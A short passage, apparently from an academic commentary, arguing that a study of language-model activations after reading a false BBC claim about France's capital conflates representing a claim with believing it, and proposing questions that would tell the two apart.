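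The same problem affects the competing answers that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured. They call both Paris and New York "beliefs" if the model's activations carry them. But a model that reads a BBC report that the French capital has moved to New York must represent New York in some way to understand the sentence. Their comparison with neutral sentences shows that asserting an answer has a larger effect than mentioning it, but not whether the model has accepted the assertion or only registered what the BBC supposedly said.

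Researchers could distinguish representing a claim from believing it as Steele and colleagues did with Anna and the red cup, by asking the model both what the BBC said the capital of France is and what the capital actually is. If the model can answer "New York" to the first question and "Paris" to the second, its representation of New York is no evidence that it believes the BBC's claim.
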